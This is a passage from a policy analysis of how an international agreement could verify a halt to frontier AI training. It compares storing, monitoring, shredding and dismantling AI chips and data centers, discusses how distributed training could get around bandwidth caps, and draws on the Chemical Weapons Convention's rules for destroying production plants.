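| Destruction | Count, test and shred the chips under observation | Months to years, depending on chip production | Lost services and the chips themselves | Dead chips handed over in place of working ones; fast replacement |

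Monitored use relies on the fact that, with the methods of 2025, training a model needs much faster links between chips than running one. Inspectors could therefore insist on slow network cables, which would let a data center run existing models but not train new ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the 2025 draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds cameras, measurements of power and heat, and checks in which inspectors rerun a declared job. MIRI, an American research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, expects it to take another two to five years to develop chips that can reliably report their own use. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site.

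Monitored use is quick to undo. A country could keep a million H100-equivalents running under monitoring, with fast network equipment in reserve. Once it had expelled the inspectors and rewired the chips, it could repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's in about two weeks.

Storage takes longer to undo if workers remove the chips from their servers. Under the MIRI draft, owners would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify, but chips left in their racks could restart as soon as the power came back.

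There are stronger ways to disable chips than removing a power supply. MIRI suggests that American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's clusters that would permanently shut down the chips. Manufacturers could also build in locks that stop a chip from working unless several governments keep renewing its license. Either device would still work if inspectors were expelled, provided the owner could not bypass it. But nobody has built one known to withstand a determined government, and a hacker who gained control of the switches could shut down a country's AI services.

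### Why stored chips lose value

The H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. By January 2026, it brought in less than 10% of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Newer chips also improve in ways that operation counts don't measure. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew almost twice as much as its raw compute, which rose 2.6-fold.

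A store of chips becomes a smaller share of the world's stock as that stock grows. If the world's stock grows 3.3-fold a year, a store that begins as 10% of the total is 3% after one year and under 1% after two. Its owner has less and less commercial reason to take it back.

The military reason weakens more slowly, if at all. A forbidden training run takes the same number of operations no matter how many chips others own. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability has fallen by a factor of about three each year. If that continued during a halt, 100,000 stored chips could do after two years what would have taken 900,000 at the start. The draft bans the research behind such gains, but governments could not be sure the ban was working. Waiting for stored chips to become obsolete is a poor substitute for destroying them.

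### How many chips exist and who owns them

Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) reports that the total had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If sales keep doubling every nine months in 2026, the total will be around 50 million by the end of the year, though the real figure could be well above or below this extrapolation.

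Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI ranks Google first, thanks to its in-house chips, called TPUs. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Negotiations over chips would therefore involve the cloud companies at least as much as the laboratories that train the best-known models.

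The chips are also concentrated geographically. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many are weaker models.

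If the United States and China destroyed the same percentage of their compute, the United States would give up about seven times as much as China but would keep its lead. A common ceiling on compute would require the United States to give up more and would erase its lead. A rule that counted chips instead of computing power would overstate what China was giving up.

### What MIRI's draft would allow

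The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a five-hundredth of the estimated compute used to train Grok 4. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, used about three times the limit. MIRI chose a low limit because nobody can predict which scale of training becomes dangerous, and because better algorithms let developers do more with the same amount of compute.

Before a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using models trained before the agreement but could not retrain them with more than 10²³ FLOP.

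To enforce these limits, the draft caps the chips that anyone may hold outside declared sites at 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their top speed in an 8-bit number format, 16 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. A small laboratory could therefore do modest experiments freely, but a forbidden run would take too long to be practical. The draft also caps the combined memory of such a set. It counts chips in different places as one cluster if fast links join them, so an owner could not avoid the cap by splitting a large cluster between buildings.

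Each country would have 120 days to find all its larger clusters and bring them into monitored facilities. It would submit a register of their locations, chip types, quantities and serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. Data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually stay where they are, while clusters below 1,000 would have to move. Owners would keep their property and could use relocated chips remotely, much as cloud customers do today.

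Destruction plays only a small part in this plan. Broken and surplus chips would count as working chips until inspectors certified their destruction, and owners could not salvage components without permission. Without certification, an owner could report 10,000 chips as scrapped and secretly keep them.

MIRI considered destroying all AI chips and decided against it. It accepts that this would force a cheater to rebuild chip production, which would be slow and conspicuous. MIRI thinks breakout might take a decade or more if countries also dismantled the supply chain. But it believes inspectors can track chips and check their use, so it does not think the extra breakout time is clearly worth losing every service that runs on them. Continued use would also give countries a reason to join, since the draft agreement denies chips to those that stay outside.

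The weakest part of the plan may be its rules for searching suspicious sites. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, let a council of 15 countries approve challenge inspections (searches that one party demands of another) by majority vote. The council in the later draft begins with only the United States and China and acts by consensus, so as Article III is worded, either country could apparently block a search of its own territory. MIRI also expects both countries to rely on their own intelligence services, which would help them find a secret site but would not get their inspectors inside.

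### Finding and counting chips

MIRI's draft includes a timetable for finding clusters, largest first. The training times below assume 8-bit arithmetic at half of top speed.

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Target for registration | Most useful methods for foreign inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, power use, sales records, site visits |
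| 10,000 | About a day | Day 1 | The same, plus monitoring of the black market |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, site visits, black-market monitoring |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Sales records, site visits, black-market monitoring |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Sales records, black-market monitoring |

MIRI rates whistleblowers as very useful to foreign inspectors for clusters of every size. The timetable is an untested plan, and it allows far more time for the smallest clusters than the draft's 120-day deadline. But most chips sit in large clusters, so inspectors could register most of the world's compute long before they found most of the sites. Liang (2026) reported that just over 60 of the largest data centers, some still under construction in July 2026, would together hold about 12 million H100-equivalents.

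Outside observers can already learn a lot about large sites. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and public documents to study one of China's largest AI data centers. It estimates that the center's buildings could supply up to 286 megawatts to AI equipment, and that its compute was about 7% of that at the largest American site. But satellite images show buildings and cooling equipment, not chips, and an analyst must know which chips are inside and how full the racks are to convert megawatts into H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten put the threshold for satellite detection at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is consistent with MIRI's view that clusters get much harder to find below that size.

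Counting the chips is a separate problem, because inspectors can't tell how many are missing unless they know how many a country should have. Public estimates are too coarse for this. Most ranges in Epoch AI's sales data run from about two thirds of the central figure to one and a half times it. If a country declared a million chips of some model and the sales estimate was also a million, the true number could still be 1.5 million. Even a 5% error in a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents would leave a million unaccounted for.

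Confidential records would be much better. Nvidia knows how many chips it has shipped, and server makers know which customers bought them. Almost all advanced AI chips pass through packaging plants in Taiwan, so Epoch AI could use customs records to trace where they went. An inspectorate with access to factory output records, customs forms and invoices could follow most chips by serial number.

Some chips would still be missing from the record. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips when the manufacturer books the sale, which can happen when they reach a server assembler, weeks or months before they run in a data center. It excludes unsold inventory. Inspectors would have to account for chips in warehouses, in transit, under repair and in the scrap trade, and diversion could go unnoticed in any of these categories.

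Smuggling creates a larger gap. MIRI estimates that smugglers have probably brought 100,000 to a million H100s into China, and Epoch AI's ownership figures for China exclude such chips. If China legally acquired about a tenth of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, smuggled chips could add 5% to 50% to its legal total. The Chinese government may not know where all the smuggled chips are, so even an honest declaration could be far too low.

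Inspectors can't monitor, seal, disable or shred a chip that nobody has declared, so none of the four options in the first table works on undeclared chips. Permitted small sets of chips raise a similar problem on a smaller scale, since someone who secretly gathered 625 sets of 16 would have a cluster of 10,000.

### A workable destruction procedure

MIRI leaves the method of destroying chips to an unwritten annex. The following procedure combines the draft's rules on chip registers with the lessons of missile elimination:

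1. **Freeze and declare.** Each country stops moving chips on an agreed date and lists them by serial number, model and location. The list includes broken chips, spares and chips that its companies own abroad.
2. **Reconcile.** Inspectors compare the list with production, customs and sales records. They investigate gaps before any shredding starts.
3. **Test samples.** Inspectors pick chips at random and run a standard task on them, measuring speed and memory.
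4. **Shred in view.** Workers feed the tested and untested chips into an industrial shredder while inspectors and cameras follow each batch from its seal to the machine.
5. **Audit.** Inspectors weigh the scrap, match it to the serial numbers and issue a certificate. They keep the right to search for undeclared chips afterward.

Testing matters because a country could hand over dead or obsolete chips and keep the good ones. If a share p of a batch is fake or dead, n random tests have a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of finding at least one such chip. For a 95% chance of catching a bad batch, inspectors must test about 300 chips if 1% are bad and about 3,000 if 0.1% are bad.

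The size of the batch also matters, because 1% of 100,000 chips is 1,000, too few for a serious training run, while 1% of 20 million is 200,000, more than enough. Inspectors would therefore have to sample each large batch separately instead of drawing one small sample for the whole country. Some chips fail in normal use, so the agreement would also need a permitted failure rate. Owners could declare dead chips in advance and deliver them separately.

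The shredder should destroy the whole chip package, which contains the main processor and its stacks of fast memory. Few suppliers make that memory, so letting owners salvage it would speed up the production of replacement chips. Power supplies, metal frames and cooling equipment are easier to buy, so destroying them would add cost without much delay. The fragments should be much smaller than a single processor, so that nobody can recover a working part.

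Shredding itself would be quick. A machine that shredded one chip every ten seconds, around the clock, would destroy 8,640 a day. Twenty such machines would take about four months to shred 20 million chips. Removing the chips from their servers and checking their numbers would probably take longer.

Chips are easier to inspect than warheads in that inspection is less likely to reveal secrets. Most are commercial products whose performance is public, and their fast memory loses its contents when the power goes off. Google's and Huawei's designs are more sensitive, and their owners might insist on running the tests themselves while inspectors watch. That would be acceptable if the inspectors chose which chips to test and supplied the task.

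### What destruction would cost

The price of computing power varies greatly from chip to chip. The figures below come from Epoch AI's sales table for 2024, except for the last column, which is calculated from the others.

| Chip | Price per chip | H100-equivalents per chip | Price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v6e | About $4,100 | 0.93 | About $4,400 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.67 | About $5,900 |
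| AMD MI300X | $12,500 | 1.32 | About $9,500 |
| Nvidia H100 | $25,000 | 1 | $25,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | $15,000 | 0.35 | About $42,000 |
| Nvidia H20, designed for export to China | $12,000 | 0.15 | About $80,000 |

Google's figure is low partly because it covers only what Google pays its suppliers and excludes a chip designer's profit. Chinese buyers paid far more for the same computing power. If the United States and China destroyed equal amounts of compute, China would probably lose more money per unit.

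The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would have cost $500 billion at the H100's price, or $190 billion at the MI300X's. Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter it reported in November 2026, according to Xinhua, so $500 billion is a little over a year of its sales at that rate. Today's stock would cost more because it is much larger, though newer chips often cost less per unit of compute. These figures exclude servers, networks and buildings, which would lose much of their value without chips.

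Destroying every AI chip could cost more in lost services than in lost hardware. Cloud customers rent AI chips to run chatbots and write software, and Google and Meta also use them to choose search results, posts and advertisements. A halt that destroyed them would interrupt businesses unrelated to training frontier models. There is no reliable estimate of that loss, but companies were already spending close to $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure because they expected it to bring in income.

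Someone would have to compensate the chips' owners. The US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. MIRI suggests that governments could buy chips outright, or buy broken ones cheaply to keep them out of repair shops. Owners and governments would dispute the valuation date, because a credible rumor of a ban would lower chip prices before the government bought any. Ownership is also complicated, because outside investors share some data centers with the technology companies that run them, and lenders hold others as collateral. OpenAI and Anthropic would lose the computing power they depend on but would receive little compensation for hardware, because they own little of it.

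### When destruction is worth the cost

The main argument for destroying chips is that inspections depend on the host government's consent. Iran removed the IAEA's cameras, and Russia refused to let New START inspections resume. The MIRI draft calls for 12 months' notice of withdrawal, but a government that had decided to break out would have little reason to wait. Once inspectors had left, it could still use running or stored chips, but not shredded ones.

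Destroying chips instead of storing them gains little unless almost all of them are destroyed. In the earlier worked example, a country could have at most about 60,000 H100-equivalents available for a breakout. If American data centers held 14 million, destroying half would leave 7 million, more than a hundred times the limit. So a plan that destroyed most chips but kept a few million for existing services would rely on inspectors and slow networks almost as heavily as MIRI's plan does.

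If fabs kept running, their new chips would also cancel much of the gain from destroying existing ones. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You) reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. That is a tenth of all the AI computing capacity sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Any destruction plan would need a cap on new chips from its first day.

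A harder objection is that one country could hide chips, as it could hide warheads under nuclear disarmament. If both countries shredded all their declared chips but one secretly kept 100,000 H100-equivalents, it would have the largest AI cluster in the world until its rival obtained new chips. If the declared chips were instead kept in monitored use or storage, the rival could restart its own within days or weeks.

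MIRI's preference for monitored use is reasonable while chip counts remain this uncertain, but its confidence that other countries would act within so short a warning time is less convincing. An agreement could also use storage as a temporary step. Both sides would seal the chips they did not need for permitted services, cap production and spend a year or two reconciling the records. If the number of chips unaccounted for fell to tens of thousands, they could start shredding the sealed chips in matching batches. If it stayed in the hundreds of thousands, they would still have the sealed chips and could renegotiate.

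## Dismantling data centers and the networks that join chips

A country could keep its AI chips but give up the means of using them together, by removing the network that joins them, scattering them among many sites, or stripping the power and cooling from their buildings. These steps spare the most expensive hardware and let many services continue, so owners would accept them more readily than shredding the chips. How much warning they add depends on how much training relies on a fast network, and developers have recently learned to train over much slower ones.

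### Why training needs fast links

To train one model on thousands of chips, developers usually give each group of chips a copy of the model and a different share of the training text. Each group calculates how its text should change the model's weights. The groups then average these changes, called gradients, before the next training step. Each weight has its own gradient, so at two bytes per gradient, the groups training a model with a trillion weights have 2 terabytes to exchange. A link of 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s) would carry that in 40 seconds, while a 1 Gb/s link would need about 4.4 hours.

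Even a 40-second exchange is too slow when a training step takes only a few seconds, so clusters give each chip its own fast link. An exchange shared among 128 chips takes about a third of a second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the number of exchanges in training DeepSeek-V3 at about 235,000. At 4.4 hours each over a slow link, they would take about 120 years.

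Serving users involves far less traffic. A group of chips that holds the whole model can answer a question without exchanging data with any other group. Only text goes in and out, at about two bytes per token (a word or piece of a word).

### Four ways to take a cluster apart

The reversal times below are rough judgments for an owner whose chips are intact.

| Measure | Uses that survive | How inspectors would check | Time to reverse |
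|---|---|---|---|
| Remove switches and optical links | Models that fit in one server | Site visits, equipment makers' records | Weeks with spares, months without |
| Cap bandwidth between small groups | Most text services | Cameras, surprise visits | Hours to weeks |
| Split chips among distant sites | Most services | Site registers, power meters, fiber records | Weeks to months, or no time if fast fiber already joins the sites |
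| Remove power and cooling | None at that site | Satellites, grid meters | Months to years |

Removing every link between servers would also rule out some permitted services. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, but Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B needs 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. An operator would have to compress the model or buy servers with more memory. Capping the links would avoid this problem, because chips in the same group could still share a large model.

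Moving chips far apart would do little by itself to stop them from training a model together. *PowerScale* (2026) cites Microsoft's "AI superfactory" as a system that already divides a model among sites, though this requires constant, high-bandwidth communication between them. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated training over long-distance fiber and found that five bits per value were enough on a small task. At that precision, a single wavelength of light in a 1,000-kilometer fiber could carry a trillion values in about six seconds. Reddy's result comes from very small models, and large ones may need more precision late in training. An agreement to scatter chips would still have to limit the fiber between sites.

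### How long a site takes to rebuild

In 2024, xAI built the first stage of its Colossus cluster, a 100,000-GPU Nvidia system in Memphis, in 122 days. Nvidia reported that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. xAI then doubled the cluster in another 92 days. It started with an empty factory and ran mobile gas turbines while waiting for a larger grid connection. Building from the ground up takes longer. At OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, construction began in June 2024 and the first buildings were in service by September 2025.

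An owner with chips, cables and a powered building could therefore reassemble a cluster within weeks. Power equipment can take far longer to replace. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated that American buyers waited an average of about two and a half years for a large power transformer in 2025, and buyers of large gas turbines reported waits of three to seven years. Network gear usually arrives sooner, but some buyers waited about a year for switches during the chip shortage of 2021 and 2022.

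These waits are a poor guide to how long a government would need, because they reflect a queue of commercial buyers. A government could jump the queue or take transformers from a closed steel mill. A determined builder can also find temporary power, as happened at Colossus. Removing a site's transformers might delay a restart by years if the country had no substitutes, but perhaps by only a few months if it did.

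Inspectors could watch for the return of power without entering the building. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that 20,000 H100s draw about 32 megawatts with cooling, day and night. Even 16 of them draw 26 kilowatts, about as much as 20 American homes. Equipment that utilities already use on local power lines could often reveal a group that small if it had its own electricity meter. A group that shared a factory's meter would not be directly visible, so inspectors would have to visit likely hosts. In many of Parshall's scenarios, this would take about 30,000 visits a year, roughly as many as American workplace-safety inspectors make now.

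### The limit proposed by Scher and Thiergart

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) analyzed in detail a bandwidth cap that would divide a data center into pods of about 128 chips. The chips in a pod would keep their fast links to each other, but the pod could exchange only 1 megabit per second (Mb/s) with anything outside it. Each pod's network equipment would have a physical switch with a slow and a fast setting. Inspectors could check the setting by camera without seeing the owner's code, data or model weights.

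They based the cap on published figures for Llama 3.1 405B:

1. **Training traffic.** Each pod must send and receive about 812 gigabytes of gradients per step. A step takes 6.2 seconds, so the pod needs 131 gigabytes per second in each direction.
2. **Serving traffic.** Sixteen chips can read about 5,000 tokens per second, which scales to 40,000 for a pod. At 17 bits per token, that is 85 kilobytes per second, about 1.5 million times less than training needs.
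3. **Allowance for better methods.** Suppose that developers exchange gradients a hundredth as often and compress them a hundredfold. Training then needs only 13.1 megabytes per second.
4. **The cap.** To slow even this improved training about a hundredfold, Scher and Thiergart set the limit at 125 kilobytes per second, or 1 Mb/s. Serving still fits under it.

A cheater might instead put different layers of one model in different pods and send the intermediate results for each token between them. Scher and Thiergart calculate that a 1 Mb/s link could carry the results for only 12.5 tokens per second in a model designed for this purpose. Compressing the results a hundredfold would raise this to 1,250 tokens per second, still about 2,000 times slower than Llama's training.

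Loading Llama through the capped link would take 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart would allow full speed occasionally, for example once every 48 hours. To enforce the cap, inspectors would have to rule out hidden radios, perhaps by enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks signals, and check the approved cables for tampering. Services that produce images or video might exceed the cap and need separate supervision.

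Scher and Thiergart expect that engineers could have such a system ready in under two years. Their numbers are illustrative, since a real limit would need data from AI developers and would have to change as methods improved. They acknowledge that a country could easily undo the cap if its politics changed, citing the American withdrawal from the Iran deal as an example.

Limits built into the chips would be harder to remove. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) lists "fixed sets", in which hardware restricts which chips can work together, as one of the tools for a global pause. Fixed sets would help mainly with future chips, while network equipment can also restrict chips already in use.

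### Training over slow links

The allowance in step 3 was a guess about where research was heading. DiLoCo, the best-known method for training across sites, lets each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. Combining changes every 100 training steps, instead of after every step, cuts traffic between sites to about a hundredth. Developers can reduce traffic further by rounding the changes to a few bits, or by sending only the largest ones and saving the rest for later rounds.

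Three projects from 2026 show how far such methods have come.

| Project | Model size | Links between sites | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Decoupled DiLoCo | 12 billion parameters | 2–5 Gb/s | Over 20 times faster than conventional methods on such links |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | At most 500 Mb/s down, 110 Mb/s up | Chips computing about 94.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | Home and office internet, hundreds of Mb/s | 63% of the efficiency of a centralized H100 cluster |

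Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that Google used the method of that name to train a model across four regions of the United States. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 Gb/s of bandwidth, compared with 198 Gb/s for conventional training. In real training runs, models trained with the method averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventional training. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, found comparable quality in models of up to 9 billion parameters, including when they simulated frequent chip failures.

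Covenant-72B is the largest model in the table. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, alternated between training for 20 minutes and exchanging updates for about 70 seconds. Compression shrank the updates by a factor of more than 146. The model performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in a data center on nearly twice as much text. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the two models' training data and recipes differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of slow links.

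Training Pluralis-8B was less efficient but worked with weaker hardware. The 330 participants mostly used consumer GPUs, and each held only a slice of the model (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, *Agora*, 2026). In DiLoCo, every site must hold a full copy, so the site with the least memory limits the size of the model (*FoMoE*, 2026).

All three runs were small by frontier standards. Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. Efficiency also falls as the number of sites grows. Epoch AI estimates that going from one copy of the model to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the compute. If that trend continued to 10,000 copies, the same result would take six times as much compute. Epoch AI still expects frontier-scale training over the internet to be technically feasible and considers gathering enough chips the harder part, which a government that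 already owned the chips would not need to do.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that training over 100 Mb/s links costs about three times as much as training in one cluster. Rahman considers chip tracking a much stronger safeguard than bandwidth caps.

A 1 Mb/s cap would be a serious obstacle to these methods. A 110 Mb/s uplink can carry at most about a gigabyte in 70 seconds. At 1 Mb/s, the same transfer would take more than two hours, so each 20-minute round of Covenant-72B would last at least seven times as long. A 128-chip pod of H100s would finish the computing in about three minutes and then wait more than two hours for the transfer, so it would run about 45 times slower than with a fast link. Both slowdowns are smaller than the hundredfold one that Scher and Thiergart wanted, and a developer could reduce them by exchanging updates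 less often. The cap would need to be lower, or the pods smaller, to leave a margin for further progress.

A looser limit would barely slow training. The MIRI draft treats separate groups of chips as one cluster if links faster than 25 Gb/s join them. That threshold is 25,000 times the speed that Scher and Thiergart would allow, and Google's simulated run needed only about a thirtieth of it. The draft also covers chips networked to run a job together, so a run over slower links would still break the rules, but inspectors who looked only for fast cables would miss it.

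### Reinforcement learning behind the cap

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers to problems, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the model's weights to favor the better ones. Writing the answers takes the same kind of computation as serving users, so a capped pod could do it at nearly full speed and send out the results as text.

The INTELLECT-2 run trained a 32-billion-parameter model over the internet. It used four times as much compute for generating answers as for updating the weights, according to Epoch AI. If a frontier run had the same split, four fifths of its compute could run on machines subject to the cap, and only a fifth would need fast links. Scher and Thiergart warned of a similar shift, in which developers spend most of their compute on generating training data, and acknowledged that the cap might then do little to slow training.

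The cap would still limit how often the answering pods received new weights. These pods currently often work with a version two to five updates old, but at 1 Mb/s a 2-terabyte model would take about six months to arrive. However, if owners could use full speed every 48 hours to load models, a cheater could load the latest weights each time. Fifty refreshes in 100 days would probably make learning slower and less stable without stopping it.

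Inspectors could prevent this by allowing owners to load only registered models and checking a digital fingerprint of each file, though the registration requirement would make the system more intrusive. Monitoring the chips' activity would not be enough. MIRI's *Summary* of its 2026 research describes a way to detect hidden training from how GPUs behave, but a pod that was only generating answers would look much like one serving customers.

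### When dismantling adds warning

Dismantling is most useful when a country keeps many working chips. The Grok 4 training run would take a million H100-equivalents two weeks. A hundredfold slowdown would stretch that to about four years, and a sevenfold slowdown to about 100 days. But these delays last only as long as the bandwidth cap does. If the government could restore the fast links within a month, breakout would take about six weeks, far short of the 240 days required in the earlier example. A bandwidth cap therefore slows cheating under inspection but adds little to breakout time once inspectors have left.

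Destroying the surplus switches and optical links would add more delay if the owner had no spares and had to order new ones. It would also be cheaper than destroying the chips. Rahman estimates that the rest of the servers adds 64% to the price of the chips, and that the equipment joining the servers into a cluster adds 23% to that total. For 100,000 H100s at $25,000 each, that equipment would cost about $900 million, against $2.5 billion for the chips. But ordinary data centers also use fast switches, so a country could borrow or stockpile them more easily than AI chips. Inspectors would have to count switches as well, and the added delay might still be only a few months.

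Removing a data center's power supply could add the longest delay, but it would also shut down every permitted service at the site. It makes sense for data centers that the agreement would leave empty. Even there, it adds little delay if the country has other buildings with enough power. Parshall counts about fifty American industrial sites that draw 150 megawatts or more. A government in a hurry could take one over, but this would be conspicuous because the government would have to close a refinery or a steel mill and install new cooling.

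If a country has destroyed its declared chips, dismantling their data centers usually adds cost but no delay, because the owner can restore the buildings while waiting for new chips. Dismantling can add delay if the country has hidden a large stock of chips. By Parshall's figures, 100,000 hidden H100s would need about 160 megawatts, including cooling. The owner could install them within weeks if an empty data center with that much power were still standing. Otherwise it would have to prepare a new site, which satellites might detect, or spread the chips among smaller sites and accept slower training. Removing the largest power connections would therefore be worthwhile if inspectors could not rule out a hidden stock of that size.

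## Destroying and converting chemical weapons plants

A state that has destroyed its AI chips can make new ones if its factories still work. Chemical disarmament faced the same problem, because a plant that makes chemical weapons uses much of the same equipment as ordinary industry. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the most detailed rules of any treaty for putting such plants beyond military use. Nearly every country has joined it, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) conducts the inspections.

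According to NACWC, India's national authority for the Convention, 14 countries declared 97 production facilities. They destroyed 74 and converted 23 to peaceful purposes, and the OPCW still monitors seven of the converted ones. In 2018, inspectors confirmed the destruction of the last two of these facilities to be destroyed, both in Syria. In 2026, Syria's new government declared another plant that its predecessor had hidden.

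### Declaration and closure

The rules are in Article V of the Chemical Weapons Convention and in OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*, which is Part V of the Convention's Verification Annex. They apply to any plant that a state designed, built or used to make chemical weapons since January 1, 1946, so governments had to declare even plants they had abandoned decades earlier.

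A declaration gives each plant's location down to the building number, its owners and operators since 1946, what it made and how much it could make in a year. If the plant is still standing, the declaration also includes a site diagram and an inventory of buildings, specialized equipment and spare parts. Iran's nuclear deal had no such rule for the Arak reactor, so Iran could buy replacement tubes without declaring them. States must also report any production equipment they have sent to or received from other countries since 1946.

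Each state's deadlines are counted from the date the Convention takes effect for it. The deadlines given here are for an original member. For states that joined more than ten years after the original members, the OPCW's Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, sets the order of destruction.

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| At once | Stop all activity except the work of closing the plant |
| Day 30 | Declare the plant |
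| Day 90 | Finish closing it |
| Days 90 to 120 | Admit inspectors, who check the inventory and attach temporary seals |
| Day 240 | Have the agreed long-term seals and instruments in place |
| Year 1 | Begin destruction |
| Year 5 | Finish destroying plants for less dangerous chemicals |
| Year 6 | Finish any conversion to civilian use |
| Year 10 | Finish destroying plants for Schedule 1 chemicals, which have few uses except as weapons |

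Closure disables a plant but leaves it standing. Workers disconnect the production equipment, block its pipes, and cut the road and rail links that heavy transport would need. The owner may make safety repairs but may not replace any process equipment, so the owner cannot use repairs to upgrade the plant before it is demolished. Inspectors can visit up to four times a year on 48 hours' notice, and they choose which items on the inventory to check.

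### Specialized and standard equipment

The Convention classifies a plant's equipment as specialized or standard. Specialized equipment includes the main production line, the machines that fill munitions, and anything else built or installed specifically for weapons work. Standard equipment is what any chemical company might own, such as pumps, tanks, fire-fighting gear and laboratory instruments. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification* applies the same division to buildings. A building is specialized if it houses specialized equipment set up for production or filling, or if it has features that an ordinary chemical plant would lack.

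When a state destroys a plant that made chemical agents, it must physically destroy both classes of equipment and both classes of building. This makes rebuilding slower, because a wrecked production line would be quicker to replace if the utilities around it still worked than if the lot were empty.

The division does matter for factories that made only the non-chemical parts of munitions, such as bomb casings. Their owners must destroy the molds and dies designed for the purpose but can keep standard equipment and buildings for permitted work. The division matters most when a plant is converted, because it determines what the owner may keep.

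### The order of destruction

States with large and small weapons industries had to disarm together without either group gaining an advantage during the process. To achieve this, the Convention uses "levelling out", which measures each state's capacity in tonnes of agent a year and sets a common level, such as a hypothetical 2,000 tonnes, for the end of year eight. A state above that level destroys its excess in two equal steps.

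| | At the start | End of year 5 | End of year 8 | End of year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger producer | 10,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Smaller producer | 4,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 0 |

Under levelling out, the larger and smaller producers become equal before either gives up its last plants, whereas equal percentage cuts would have preserved the larger producer's lead until the last day. A state that destroys a production plant must also destroy the plants that supplied it or loaded its product into munitions, so it cannot meet its quota by scrapping one stage and keeping the rest.

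The owner chooses the method of destruction and submits a detailed plan 180 days before work begins. The Executive Council and the owner should agree on the plan at least 60 days before the start. If they disagree about one part, the rest goes ahead. If they can't agree on how to verify the destruction, inspectors monitor it continuously, in person and with instruments, so a deadlock leads to more inspection. New START had no such fallback, and the United States and Russia argued for years over launchers converted under the treaty.

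Once the OPCW confirms that every item on the inventory is gone, it removes its instruments and stops its regular inspections of the site. This saves considerable inspection work, since a converted plant needs inspectors for at least another ten years.

### Who may convert a plant

Article V of the Chemical Weapons Convention, as published by the OPCW, lets a state ask to keep a plant for peaceful purposes only "in exceptional cases of compelling need". An original member had to apply within 30 days if the plant was already doing civilian work, and within four years if not. The application must explain why the state needs the plant and how the conversion will prevent it from serving as standby weapons capacity.

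Inspectors then visit, and the OPCW's director-general recommends conditions. The Executive Council passes its recommendation to the conference of all member states, which decides. If any member objects, the states concerned have up to 90 days to find a solution. The conference tries to decide by consensus but can approve a conversion by a two-thirds vote, so a single rival can't block it. Work can't begin until the owner and the OPCW have signed an agreement on the conditions and inspections for the plant.

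The owner must destroy all specialized equipment and remove the buildings' special features. The owner may not use the converted plant for Schedule 1 chemicals or chemicals on the next most restricted list, and needs the Council's permission for other highly toxic products. The converted plant must be no more capable of returning to weapons production than any other civilian facility that does not handle Schedule 1 chemicals.

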